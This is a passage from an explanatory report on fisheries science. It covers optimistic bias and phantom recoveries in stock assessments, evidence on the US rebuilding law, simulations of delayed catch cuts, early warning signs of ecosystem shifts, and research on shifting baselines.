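These errors can change the estimated history of a whole group of fisheries. The latest assessments put average relative biomass in 2007 at 0.35, whereas assessments made more than eight years earlier put it at 0.48. The paper describes the older figure as 30% higher, although the rounded values give 37%. The latest assessments still show a recovery, to 0.47 in 2017, but the healthy stocks account for it, and the overfished stocks stayed low on average.

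The most widely reported result is a projection that 24 of the 230 stocks have probably collapsed, compared with 13 in the latest assessments. The researchers assumed that, after ten more years, each stock's latest assessment would turn out to be as biased as its past ones. They supported this assumption by finding no sign that bias had become smaller in more recent assessments. The same adjustment raises the number of stocks below 0.2, a common limit for requiring managers to act, from 41 to 53.

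### Phantom recoveries

Assessors overestimated overfished stocks mainly in the final year of each assessment, and much less in earlier years. This distorts the trend as well as the level. Suppose a stock stays at 20% of its peak for a decade. An assessment that estimates the early years correctly but puts the last one at 28% will show the stock starting to recover. If a later assessment corrects that year to 20% but puts its own final year at 28%, managers will again see a recovery that seems to have just begun.

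Edgar and colleagues found that older assessments of overfished stocks generally showed biomass rising over their final two years, but that the rise had disappeared from the latest assessments. They call these apparent increases phantom recoveries. A manager who trusts one overestimates the stock and wrongly believes that the current catch limit is letting it grow.

In *Taking stock of global fisheries*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Froese and Pauly (2024) ask why assessors who knew of a strong bias did not correct for it, citing North Sea sole as an example. They want agencies to remove known bias from estimates of depleted stocks, and managers to use the lower confidence limit instead of the middle estimate when there is strong doubt about a model's results. They also advise managers to apply common sense when the same depleted stock keeps appearing to recover.

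### Why the newest estimate leans towards stability

Assessors have the least information about the most recent year, as with the 1982 year-class of northern cod, so they fill the gap with assumptions about how many young fish are joining the stock and how many fish are dying naturally. If those assumptions reflect average past conditions, they pull the newest estimate towards that average. An unusual survey result, such as the one for northern cod in 1986, also distorts estimates most when it is new, because there is no later survey to check it against.

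Froese and Pauly argue that most of the error arises because standard models assume depleted stocks are more productive than they are, and so predict growth that does not happen. A simple two-parameter model matched records from nearly 100 stocks better than a widely used complex model did. Froese took part in that comparison, and both men have long argued for simpler models, so tests by other modellers would carry more weight.

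Assessors' expectations may also affect assessments. A complex model can have more than 40 parameters and settings, so assessors can adjust it until the result looks plausible. Edgar and colleagues cite an Australian assessment of a fish called tailor whose report described the adjustments needed to avoid projecting a collapse. They suspect that other assessors make similar adjustments without telling managers clearly. *The reproducibility crisis meets stock assessment science* (Satterthwaite, 2023) looks for inadvertent bias in how agencies prioritise and review assessments.

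A pull towards the past matters most when a stock is changing. Suppose that each year's estimate is the average of last year's estimate and a perfectly accurate new survey. If the stock changes by a factor g each year, the ratio of the estimate to the true stock settles at g/(2g − 1), the same formula as for the 50 percent rule in the northern cod fishery.

| Yearly change in the stock | Estimate divided by true stock |
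|---|---|
| Grows 20% | 0.86 |
| No change | 1.00 |
| Falls 10% | 1.13 |
| Falls 20% | 1.33 |
| Falls 30% | 1.75 |

Assessment models are all less crude than this, but the data have a similar pattern, with growing stocks underestimated and shrinking ones overestimated. The method is accurate for a stable stock, so its accuracy in stable years is little evidence of how it will perform in a decline. Averaging keeps managers from reacting to every noisy survey, but it lengthens the observation lag.

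Assessments can also err towards pessimism. *Bayesian stock assessment of Pacific herring in Prince William Sound, Alaska* describes a model that tended to underestimate recent biomass. The paper tests the model by removing the last years of data one at a time, rerunning the model, and comparing each result with the full run. The average relative difference, called Mohn's rho, was −0.15, meaning that the newest estimates were about 15% too low. This test isolates the effect of new data because the model stays fixed, whereas the comparison by Edgar and colleagues also reflects changes in the models.

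### Is the latest assessment nearest the truth?

Nobody knows the true biomass of any of the 230 stocks. Edgar and colleagues treat the latest assessment as the most accurate on average because it draws on the longest data series and the most knowledge of how to build the model. Steven Cadrin, a stock-assessment scientist at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, rejects this. In *Counting all the fish in the sea may be even trickier than scientists thought* (2024), a New York Times report reprinted in West Hawaii Today, he calls the findings "invalid", partly because newer assessments may be just as prone to error. Ray Hilborn of the University of Washington objects in the same report that many managers already check and correct for retrospective bias. Boris Worm of Dalhousie University, who was not involved in the study, thinks it is groundbreaking because it shows a bias towards optimism.

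Stock-assessment scientists do not appear to have published a formal comment on the paper, and its authors do not appear to have published a reply to Cadrin or Hilborn. An earlier dispute about Australian fisheries did reach a journal. *Weaknesses in stock assessment modelling and management practices affect fisheries sustainability* (2019) answers critics of a paper that had linked falling catches to falling fish populations, and repeats its authors' concern that managers are not cautious enough.

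Cadrin is right that a later estimate can be wrong. If scientists assume too low a rate of natural death, or if crews hide part of their catch, every assessment of the stock may contain the same error. More years of data would then make the estimates more consistent but no more accurate. But random errors in the latest assessments cannot easily explain an average gap of 11.5% across 230 stocks, because they would push some comparisons up and others down. If the older assessments were unbiased, the latest ones would have to be too low on average to produce that gap. If the usual pattern still holds, the latest estimates of overfished stocks are also too high in their most recent years, and the true bias is larger than the measured one.

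The contrast between overfished and healthy stocks is less certain, because the researchers used the latest assessment both to sort the stocks and to judge the older estimates. Even if assessments had only random errors and no bias, some stocks would land in the overfished group only because their latest estimate was too low, which would make their older estimates look too high. The opposite would happen in the healthy group, so chance alone could produce some of the contrast. Edgar and colleagues got similar results when they sorted the stocks by their status five years earlier, which helps, but an error that runs through the whole of the latest assessment would affect both sortings. This problem does not affect the overall average, which does not depend on the sorting.

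Researchers who simulate a fish population know its true size, so they don't need a benchmark to check estimates against. *Improving risk assessments in conservation ecology* uses simulated populations to calculate how often the final-year estimate of depletion is wrong by at least 50%, and maps how this risk varies with the species' life history. Such tests can show which methods fail and when, but only for populations that behave like the simulated ones.

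The stocks that Edgar and colleagues studied were also unusually well monitored. According to Hilborn, about half of the world's fish stocks have no assessment, which is a more basic problem for their managers than a biased one.

### The US rebuilding law

One way to test whether stock assessments are good enough to guide decisions is to see whether laws that rely on them work. The United States has such a law. In 1996 Congress amended its main fisheries statute, now called the Magnuson-Stevens Act, to require a rebuilding plan for any stock that falls below a set size, often half the biomass that would support the largest sustainable catch. The plan must have at least a 50% chance of restoring the stock to the full biomass within ten years, unless the stock's biology makes this impossible. In 2006 Congress gave managers two years to put a plan in place after declaring a stock overfished,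 and required annual catch limits.

Frank and Oremus (2025), in *Regulating Biological Resources*, estimate the effect of these provisions by comparing 49 US stocks that fell below the reference point and entered rebuilding with European Union stocks that also fell below a safe limit. The data run from 1990 to 2016, and the EU adopted comparable provisions only in 2013 and put them fully into effect in 2020. Using difference-in-differences, they measure how much each US stock changed from the year before it fell below the reference point, then subtract the change in the European stocks over the same calendar years.

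Six to ten years after crossing the line, the US stocks had 52.2% more biomass than the comparison predicted. The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 16% to 100%. In the first five years the gain was only about 10% and may have been due to chance. The figure of "almost half" that also circulates comes from an earlier draft, Frank and Oremus (2022), which used Canadian stocks as well as European ones and estimated a gain of 47.7%. The 2025 version is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed.

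The older US record gives little support to the idea that depleted stocks would have recovered naturally without a rebuilding law. Frank and Oremus looked at US stocks that fell below the reference point before 1989, when no law required rebuilding, and found that biomass dropped by a further 44.9% over the following five to ten years. After 1995, stocks in the same position grew by 97.9%. Fishing technology, markets and ocean conditions also changed between the two periods, and the researchers could control for these only roughly. The European comparison only partly addresses natural recovery, because it does not line up the European stocks by the year in which each one fell below its limit.

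The evidence is weakest on how the law worked. A rebuilding plan is supposed to work by reducing fishing, but across all the US stocks the estimated fall in catch was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and fishing mortality did not differ clearly from Europe's. When Frank and Oremus left out New England, where boats often exceeded their limits, fishing mortality fell by 11.7% relative to Europe. Stocks that crossed the threshold before 2000 saw no consistent cut in catch, but for those that crossed it later the cuts averaged 30% to 60%. The later group also gained more biomass, about 75%, although the difference from the overall estimate could be due to chance. This suggests that the law had little effect until managers learned to carry it out.

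The evidence for the law's financial benefits is more limited than the evidence for its biological benefits. For at least 69% of the rebuilt stocks studied, revenue over the whole period was worth more than the estimated revenue without the law. But the analysis included only successfully rebuilt stocks, so it could not count losses from plans that were still under way or had failed.

### When a binding rule relies on a biased estimate

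Frank and Oremus take their biomass figures from stock assessments, so phantom recoveries could have inflated the measured benefit of the law. But they are unlikely to explain all of that benefit, for three reasons. Scientists assess European stocks with similar methods, so much of any shared bias should cancel out in the comparison. Many of the figures are estimates for years well before the end of an assessment, where the bias is smaller. Frank and Oremus also found the recovery in the raw survey data, which don't depend on an assessment model.

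The US evidence therefore suggests that managers can rebuild stocks with imperfect assessments if a rule requires them to act when an estimate is low. In the northern cod fishery, the longest delay came after scientists had corrected their estimate, while ministers were deciding how closely to follow it. A rule like the American one shortens the decision lag by limiting that choice, but it does not shorten the observation lag, because managers do not have to act until the estimate falls below the threshold.

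The overestimates Edgar and colleagues found would delay the response to a shrinking stock. If a stock is shrinking by 20% a year and the estimate is 11.5% too high, the estimate falls below the limit about six months after the stock does. If the estimate is twice the true figure, the delay is about three years. In that case, a rule that applies below 20% of peak biomass would first take effect when the stock was down to 10%, the threshold for collapse.

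Managers can compensate by setting the catch limit some margin below what the assessment allows. The Lenfest Ocean Program's *Buffers for Scientific Uncertainty in Stock Assessments* explains that many already do, but that the right size for the margin is unclear. In the US data, stocks recovered better when the margin was larger, and also when crews stayed within the limits. Neither pattern proves causation, since managers may find it easier to be cautious, and crews to comply, when a stock is already growing.

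Edgar and colleagues also recommend a separate "red team" of assessors who are encouraged to develop pessimistic scenarios. The team could expose a phantom recovery before managers raise the catch. The risk from a phantom recovery is greatest when a rebuilding plan ends, because in the US data catches rose by about 37% in the first year after managers declared a stock rebuilt. Biomass then held steady for the next few years, which is reassuring if the assessments for those years are right.

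Boats in New England exceeded their catch limits more often than boats in other regions, and 75% of these cases involved stocks that were below the reference point or in rebuilding. Many of the limits were also higher than current estimates of the largest sustainable catch. Frank and Oremus suggest that assessors may have overestimated the health of the stocks when managers set the limits. If so, even crews that stayed within the limits could have been overfishing.

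## Simulations of delayed fishery management

Simulations let researchers isolate the effect of delay by running an invented fishery many times and changing only how long the managers wait. Researchers cannot do this with real fisheries, such as northern cod, because too much else changes at the same time. Simulation results apply to real fisheries only as far as the invented fish and managers resemble real ones.

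Brown, Fulton and colleagues (2012) built a simple model of this kind in *How long can fisheries management delay action* to study how long managers can put off changing the catch when the environment changes how fast a stock grows.

### How the model works

The fish follow the Schaefer model, a standard equation in fisheries science:

next year's stock = B + rB(1 − B/K) − H

B is the weight of the stock, H is the year's catch, and K is the carrying capacity, the largest stock the environment can support. The variable r is the growth rate of a very small stock. The stock adds little weight when it is small, because few fish are breeding, or when it is crowded, because food and space run short. Growth peaks at rK/4, when B is half of K. This amount is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch the stock can support indefinitely.

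In the main runs, the carrying capacity K is 20 units and the growth rate r starts at 0.5. The stock starts at 10 units with a catch of 2.5, which growth exactly replaces, so the fishery is well managed at first. The growth rate varies randomly from year to year, and over 50 years its average falls by half, stays level, or rises by half, depending on the run.

The scientists in the model cannot see the true stock. They estimate it from CPUE, with a random error of about 20%, and a harvest rule converts the estimate into a recommended catch. If the estimate is above an upper reference point of 10 units, the rule recommends the maximum catch of 2.5. If it is below a limit reference point of 4 units, the rule recommends no fishing. Between the two, the recommended catch is

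2.5 × (estimate − 4)/6

The maximum of 2.5 is based on the original growth rate, so the advice goes out of date as growth changes. Brown and colleagues designed the simulation this way because many real assessments also assume a constant environment.

Managers then decide whether to follow the advice. With a delay of D years, they cut the catch only after the recommendation has been below the current catch for D years in a row, but they accept an increase at once. The researchers made the delay one-sided because cuts are unpopular. They cite a precedent from Canada's Atlantic groundfish fisheries, where managers applied the 50 percent rule to cuts but made increases in full.

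Because the years must be consecutive, the actual wait can be longer than D. Suppose the stock has dropped from 10 units to 8.75. With an error of 20%, the estimate will still be 10 or more about one year in four, and each time the managers start counting again.

Brown and colleagues ran the model 5,000 times for each delay from 0 to 15 years, with each run lasting up to 50 years. They counted a stock as collapsed if it fell below 5% of carrying capacity, and ended the run at that point.

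### A stock whose growth halves

A simpler case with the same parameters shows why waiting is harmful. It has no random variation, and the growth rate drops at once from 0.5 to 0.25. The stock of 10 units now grows by 1.25 a year instead of 2.5, but the boats still take 2.5. The table shows the stock left after each further year at the old catch, and the catch the harvest rule would allow if managers began to follow it then.

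| Years at the old catch | Stock left | Catch the rule then allows | Length of closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.75 | 1.98 | none |
| 2 | 7.48 | 1.45 | none |
| 3 | 6.15 | 0.90 | none |
| 4 | 4.72 | 0.30 | none |
| 5 | 3.12 | 0 | 2 years |
| 6 | 1.27 | 0 | 6 years |
| 7 | gone | | |

The decline speeds up because a smaller stock grows less while the catch stays the same. The stock loses 1.25 units in the first year and 1.84 in the sixth. Managers who respond after two years have to cut the catch by about 40%, but those who wait five years have to close the fishery. Waiting six years triples the length of the closure, and by the seventh year the stock is gone.

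Even if managers start following the rule after only two years, the stock settles at about 6.7 units rather than returning to 10, and the catch settles at about 1.1, because the rule still uses the old maximum of 2.5. To get the stock back to 10 units and the catch to 1.25, managers would also have to notice that growth had halved and lower the maximum to match.

### Results of the simulations

In the full simulations, growth declines by only 1% of its starting value each year, so managers have more time than in the example. When growth is falling, Brown and colleagues find that delays of more than about five years raise the risk of collapse. In one illustrative run where managers wait ten years, catches are steadier at first than in the matching run without a delay, but the stock collapses after 31 years. When growth is rising, the risk stays close to zero even with long delays.

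The total catch over 50 years follows a similar pattern. When growth is falling, delays of less than five years make little difference, but a 15-year delay lowers the total by about 40% on average. When growth is rising, the same delay lowers it by only about 5%. Long delays also make the catch more variable, since managers who put off small cuts end up making large ones. Both effects defeat the usual purpose of delaying, which is to keep catches high and steady.

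Part of the 40% loss comes from ending the run when a stock collapses, which leaves no catch for the remaining years. The researchers justify this with evidence that stocks that have declined by 95% recover little even after 15 years of reduced fishing. The pattern was similar with collapse thresholds from 1% to 20% of carrying capacity and with two other growth equations.

Long delays were much more dangerous when a stock's growth was highly variable, because a run of bad years may come while managers are waiting. They were also much more dangerous under depensation, in which a small stock grows more slowly than the Schaefer model predicts, for example because too few spawners gather to fertilise the eggs. Hyperstability also raised the risk of collapse and lowered the catch, although Brown and colleagues tested only a mild form, in which a stock that has halved appears to have lost 38%.

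### Fast and slow stocks

In 50-year simulations, slow-growing species collapsed less often than fast-growing ones. But when the researchers scaled the length of each simulation to the species' growth rate, so that each ran for about 50 generations, the results were similar. The effect of a delay depends on its length relative to the time the stock takes to change.

The example makes the relation exact. If growth and fishing run continuously instead of in yearly steps, and the catch stays at the old maximum sustainable yield after growth halves, the stock is gone after

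π/r years

where r is the original growth rate. That gives 6.3 years for r = 0.5, 12.6 years for r = 0.25 and 63 years for r = 0.05, which are the fast, medium and slow growth rates in the simulations. A five-year delay uses up 80% of the available time for the fast stock and 8% for the slow one. As with a doubling time, only the ratio counts.

This result seems to contradict the usual view that slow-growing fish are the most vulnerable to overfishing. The model starts with fishing at maximum sustainable yield, where boats take 25% of the fast stock each year but only 2.5% of the slow one. Real fleets often fish slow stocks much harder than this from the start. Slow stocks also take longer to rebuild, so in the example a closure that lasts two years for the fast stock would last roughly twenty for the slow one.

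### What the results depend on

The one-sided delay has a large effect because estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, but managers act quickly only on the high ones. When a noisy survey makes the stock look too large, they raise the catch immediately, then need D years of lower advice before they reduce it.

Brown and colleagues therefore also tried symmetrical delays, in which managers are as slow to raise the catch as to cut it. When growth was stable or rising, the risk of collapse was lower overall. When growth was falling, the risk no longer rose steadily with the delay, and it dropped for delays of 8 to 11 years. With these delays, managers allow overfishing during the first decade, but usually not for long enough to destroy the stock. They then cut the catch and are just as slow to raise it again, which gives the fish time to recover.

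The researchers doubt this would happen in practice, because symmetrical delays mostly come from gaps between assessments, which are usually shorter than eight years. The finding is still useful because it distinguishes delays in cutting catches, which harm the stock, from delays in raising them, which can protect it.

The simulations also optimistically assume that every stock starts out sustainably fished and that boats obey the limits managers set. Neither was true of the northern cod fishery, so the model's five-year figure probably understates the harm that delay could do there.

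### How long managers actually wait

To choose a realistic range of delays, Brown and colleagues searched the scientific literature and official reports for cases in which managers were slow to act on advice. The table lists the main cases.

| Fishery | Delay | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sharks and rays, North Sea | 2 years | Assessments only every two years |
| Australian Commonwealth fisheries | 3–5 years | Timetable for strategic assessments |
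| Herring, North Sea and Skagerrak | 5 years | Not given |
| Orange roughy, south-east Australia | 5–7 years | Long debate over the sustainable catch |
| Cod, North Sea and Skagerrak | 8 years, continuing in 2009 | Not given |
| Lake IJsselmeer, the Netherlands | 15–25 years, continuing in 2008 | Protecting fishers from short-term losses |

The listed examples are not a representative sample, and a search for delays will tend to find long ones. They do suggest that institutional timetables cause delays of up to about five years, and that the longest delays occur when people know the stock is declining but do not want to accept the losses from cutting the catch. Several orange roughy stocks had already collapsed by the time Australian managers imposed the recommended catch limits.

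The original list also included two whale cases, which the researchers later corrected. In the North Pacific, the International Whaling Commission took 12 years to work out a scheme for managing minke whales, but it allowed no commercial catch in the meantime, so the delay did not harm the stock. Scientists had tested the five-year interval between its reviews in simulations and found it adequate.

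### Margin in place of speed

Managers who cannot act faster can allow less fishing from the start. Brown and colleagues compared three changes to the harvest rule that would do this: lowering the maximum catch, raising the upper reference point, and raising the limit reference point.

Lowering the maximum catch worked best. Raising the limit reference point made little difference, and raising the upper reference point helped mainly when the stock estimates were accurate. Both reference points depend on someone noticing that the stock has fallen below them, which is less likely when the data are poor. A lower maximum protects the stock even when nobody notices a decline.

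The example shows how much time a lower catch can give managers. Suppose they had long held the catch somewhat below 2.5, so that the stock had settled at a higher level before growth halved, and then did not respond at all.

| Yearly catch | Stock when growth halves | Stock five years later | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 10.0 | 3.1 | Year 7 |
| 2.25 (10% lower) | 13.2 | 8.0 | Year 11 |
| 2.00 (20% lower) | 14.5 | 10.2 | Year 15 |

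Cutting the catch by 20% more than doubles the time until collapse. The stock has further to fall, and it falls more slowly because the gap between the catch and new growth is smaller. If managers waited five years, the stock would still be above the upper reference point at the lowest catch, but they would have to close the fishery at the highest.

Brown and colleagues used the full model to calculate how much catch managers would give up by keeping such a margin. To keep the risk of collapse at 5% or less, managers with a delay of under five years had to give up less than 5% of the catch over 50 years. With longer delays, they had to give up about 15% if growth was falling, and 5% to 10% if it was stable or rising. Managers can therefore use a margin to compensate for a slow response, and AI developers can do the same by acting on test results well short of the level they consider dangerous.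 But the margin reduces the crews' catch every year, including the many years in which nothing goes wrong.

Better information reduces the loss from delay but does not eliminate it. When the simulated scientists updated their growth estimate each year, using the average of the previous five years, managers with long delays still had to give up about 10% of the catch if growth was falling. If growth was rising, updating led to worse results, because the scientists raised the maximum catch and so removed the margin that had compensated for the delay.

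*Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity* (Collie, Bell and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the value of updating depends on lag. The study uses three stocks whose productivity had changed over time to compare harvest rules that adapt to such changes with rules that stay fixed. The adaptive rules kept more fish in the sea during poor periods and allowed larger catches in good ones. They did better than fixed rules when changes in productivity were large and lasted for decades, and when managers adjusted fishing soon after assessing productivity. With longer lags or weaker signals, a fixed rule is the better choice.

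Managers can also make part of the response automatic by limiting the share of the stock that boats take, for example by limiting fishing effort, instead of setting a tonnage. The catch then shrinks with the stock, even before anyone has assessed the decline. If boats in the example took 25% of the stock each year instead of a fixed 2.5 units, 5.9 units would remain after five years with no response from managers, compared with 3.1. The stock would still decline, but more slowly. The method also depends on catchability staying the same, and for northern cod it changed.

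### Delay and rebuilding

Shertzer and Prager (2007), in *Delay in fishery management*, simulated how delay affects the recovery of already depleted stocks. Across a range of fisheries, the longer managers waited, the larger the catch cuts had to be and the longer they had to last. Prompt action led to faster recovery and a higher total catch. The simulated stocks collapsed most often either under depensation or when fishing took juveniles while catchability changed with stock size without the assessors' knowledge. The second condition includes hyperstability.

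Simulations based on data from actual fisheries show the same pattern. In *The cost of management delay*, Mangin, Cisneros-Mata and colleagues (2018) modelled 28 Mexican fisheries that supply about 60% of the country's catch. In their most ambitious reform, the government ends illegal fishing, sets the most profitable fishing rate and gives fishers secure rights. The stocks that could recover took an average of 6 years to do so with immediate reform, 14 years with a 5-year delay and 30 years with an 18-year delay.

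These averages appear to be measured from the present and so to include the delay. If they do, a five-year delay adds about three years of rebuilding on top of the five years of waiting. Average profits fall by $51 million a year with a five-year delay and by $96 million a year with a ten-year delay.

The Mexican model assumes that managers have perfect information, that everyone obeys the new rules, and that reform costs nothing, so it probably overstates what the government would gain by acting at once. It also shows why governments wait. Under the full reform, the total catch stays below the no-reform level until the seventh year, although profits are higher by the third. Fishers who need this year's income may reasonably object to a policy that pays off later.

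In other ecosystems, recovery can take much longer than the delay in responding. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Time is of essence when restoring ecosystems* (2020) describes a simulated lake that turns from clear to murky because of nutrients from households. The lake recovers quickly if the local government responds immediately. But if its policy takes effect five years after the lake has passed its tipping point, restoration takes close to 40 years, because by then the murky state has begun to reinforce itself.

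### Early warnings and slow remedies

Delay would do less harm if managers could see a collapse coming. Ecologists have proposed statistical warning signs for regime shifts, which are sudden, lasting changes in an ecosystem. As an ecosystem nears such a shift, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations grow and each measurement more closely resembles the previous one. *Turning back from the brink* (Biggs, Carpenter and Brock, 2009) examines whether these signs appear early enough to be useful.

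The model simulates a lake in which large predatory fish eat smaller, plankton-eating fish, and the small fish eat young predators. When predators are common, they keep the number of small fish low and their own young survive. If anglers take too many predators, the small fish multiply and eat more of the young, and the lake can shift to a state with few predators. Building houses along the shore can cause the same shift, because owners clear the fallen trees in which young predators hide.

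*Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (Environmental Research Web, 2009) reports that a cut in angling could still prevent a permanent change ten years after the shift had begun, while habitat restoration had to start at least 45 years before the shift. Both results come from the same model, with the same lake, fish and threshold, so the 55-year difference is due to how quickly people can change each cause. A government can stop angling within a season, but restoring habitat requires new trees to grow, age and fall into the water.

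In the model, the warning signs rose sharply only once the shift was under way. Managers could still save the lake then if they cut the catch immediately, but it was decades too late to save it by restoring habitat. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010), a summary of the study, concludes that managing such systems by trial and error, waiting for evidence of harm, is unwise. That conclusion is too strong for overfishing alone, since fast cuts to the catch could still work after the evidence was clear.

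Field evidence on the warning signs is mixed. In an experiment at Peter Lake in Wisconsin, Carpenter and his colleagues detected signs 15 months before the food web flipped, according to Scientific American's *Ecosystems on the Brink*, which is enough time to close a fishery. But the method required intense, continuous monitoring, which Carpenter concedes in *Early warning signal for ecosystem catastrophe detected* (2011) may not be practical everywhere. A later study of records from real lakes found that the signals had limited applicability (*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*).

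Biggs and colleagues suggest that researchers should identify the indicator level at which managers must act, rather than look for a change in the indicator. This level would work like a reference point in a harvest rule. The slower the remedy, the further from the threshold managers would have to set it.

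## Studies of shifting baselines

To set a threshold in advance, managers need some idea of what a healthy stock looks like, and that idea may change along with the stock. In a short 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, the biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks it found at the start of its career as normal and measures later change from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and takes those as normal. Over several generations, a fishery could lose most of its fish while nobody sees more than part of the decline.

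Pauly supported this claim with reasoning and anecdotes. In one, a colleague's grandfather, who fished between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s, was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got tangled in his mackerel nets. In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, Pauly recalls writing the essay quickly to fill a blank page for an editor. He had not surveyed scientists about what they considered normal, so the essay offered a hypothesis for others to test.

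### Comparing generations

In 2009 Sarah Papworth and colleagues set out what researchers must show before claiming to have found shifting baseline syndrome. They distinguished two forms. In generational amnesia, younger people do not know about past conditions because older people have not passed the knowledge on. In personal amnesia, people forget what they saw themselves and believe things were always as they are now.

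Papworth and colleagues set two conditions for claiming either generational or personal amnesia. The environment must have changed, and the changes people perceive must be consistent with the biological data. If both conditions hold, a difference in perception by age or experience suggests generational amnesia, and a belief that the past was like the present suggests personal amnesia. Without these conditions, a researcher could mistake nostalgia for knowledge that the young have lost.

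Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues published the best-known test in a fishery in 2005. They interviewed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had declined steeply over about 60 years. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as young fishers did. On their best day ever, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large predatory fish, as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers knew that large species had ever been common, although people who remembered it were still alive.

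Some of the gap in best catches would exist even in a stable fishery, because a forty-year career includes more chances of an exceptional day than a five-year one. But the difference in career length is unlikely to produce a 25-fold gap. Longer careers also help to explain why old fishers could name more lost species. This doesn't undermine generational amnesia, the claim that younger people fail to learn about changes that happened before their time.

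*Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports a similar pattern among fishers at Arraial do Cabo in Brazil. Among the older fishers who used beach seines, which are nets hauled in from the shore, 73% recognised one shark species as overexploited, while beginners thought it was naturally rare. A manager would try to rebuild an overexploited species but leave a naturally rare one alone. The fishers had also switched targets as the large fish declined, and some of their main catches were species that earlier crews had ignored or used as bait.

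Evidence from outside fisheries links lost knowledge to weaker support for conservation. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* used large online questionnaires to ask the British public about ten bird species. Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020) reports that the results showed generational amnesia, and that a few participants also had personal amnesia, meaning they judged the birds' current numbers well but remembered no change. When asked about protecting the three most threatened species, older participants were more likely both to know how the species was declining and to favour action for two of them, the house sparrow and the tree pipit. The survey can't show that the knowledge caused the support, because older people may differ in other ways.

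*Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2021) found a different result in interviews with 44 professionals and volunteers who monitored or managed birds in England or set conservation targets for them. The researchers asked about the current, maximum and target numbers of six species, and participants' experience had no significant effect on their answers. With only 44 people, the study could have missed a small effect, but its power analysis suggested that any such effect would be too small to matter in practice. The priority participants gave each species did vary with experience, but the pattern suggested generational amnesia for only one of the six.

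The difference may arise because professionals consult survey records while the public relies on memory, but the interviews did not test this explanation. If it is right, records can protect the people who use them from shifting baselines even when others forget past conditions.

### Trophy photographs from Key West

Old photographs can supply a record where nobody kept catch data. McClenachan (2009), in *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, measured 1,275 fish in photographs from Key West, Florida. Two companies there ran day trips on large charter boats and afterwards hung the biggest fish on a display board. A professional photographer took the pictures from 1956 to 1985, and McClenachan took her own in 2007. The boards had stayed the same height, so she used them as a scale to measure each fish's length, then estimated its weight from that.

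Between the late 1950s and 2007, the average weight of trophy fish fell 88%, from 19.9 kg to 2.3 kg, mostly because the species caught changed. Sharks were the only group that clearly became smaller, with their average length falling from nearly two metres to less than one. The table shows the number of trophy fish from two other groups, groupers of the genus *Epinephelus* and snappers.

| Period | Fish measured | Average length | Groupers | Snappers |
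|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1960 | 424 | 91.7 cm | 110 | 70 |
| 1965–1979 | 400 | 90.0 cm | 44 | 65 |
| 1980–1985 | 41 | 59.5 cm | 0 | 9 |
| 2007 | 410 | 42.4 cm | 6 | 286 |

Between the first two periods the number of groupers fell by more than half, but average length hardly changed because other large fish took their place on the boards. Anyone tracking only trophy size would have missed the loss, much as northern cod assessors could miss a decline by watching catch rates. Bans in the 1990s on catching two large grouper species explain some of the later change, but when McClenachan left out the protected species, average length still fell significantly.

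The price of a trip stayed between $40 and $48 a day throughout, in 2007 dollars. The number of passengers per trip did not change significantly between 1982 and 2006. McClenachan interprets this as a shifted baseline among the customers, who paid as much as ever for a much smaller catch. Her evidence that the fish changed is strong, but her evidence about perception is indirect, since she did not ask passengers what they expected. They may have been paying mainly for a day at sea, or the boats' running costs may have set the price.

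Fishing had already changed the reef before the 1950s photographs were taken. Commercial boats had fished for large groupers since at least the 1880s and had reduced the sharks in the 1930s and 1940s. In a news item for the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, Aguilera (2009) quotes McClenachan's adviser, Jeremy Jackson, who faulted fishery managers for assuming that the reefs they saw in the 1980s were pristine.

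### Baselines that move within years

A baseline can also move within one person's life. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how soon people stop remarking on unusual weather. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted those about weather for each county and week. They compared these counts with how far each county's temperatures over the previous 15 years departed from its 1981–1990 average for the same week.

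People posted more about weather that was unusual for the place and season. But if a county had been unusually cold at that time of year for more than five years in a row, the cold no longer drew extra comment. Comment on humid heat faded even faster, though the estimate was less precise. The researchers infer that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to years two to four.

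Moore and colleagues also tested whether people had stopped posting about the weather because it no longer bothered them. They scored the mood of posts that did not mention the weather and found that extreme temperatures still made posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure.

If people compare the present with a fixed number of years ago, steady change always looks the same size to them. For example, if a fish stock shrinks by 5% a year and people compare it with the stock of five years earlier, they always see a decline of about 23%.

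| Years since the decline began | True loss | Loss that people perceive |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 23% |
| 10 | 40% | 23% |
| 20 | 64% | 23% |
| 45 | 90% | 23% |

Moore and colleagues found the same effect when they applied their estimated baseline to climate projections with high emissions. The United States warms a great deal over the century, but 26% of the years are cooler than people would expect from recent experience. This projection assumes that Americans in 2090 will form expectations the same way Twitter users did in 2016. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* adds that the study does not show whether the loss of interest affects people's beliefs about climate change, which also depend on their politics.

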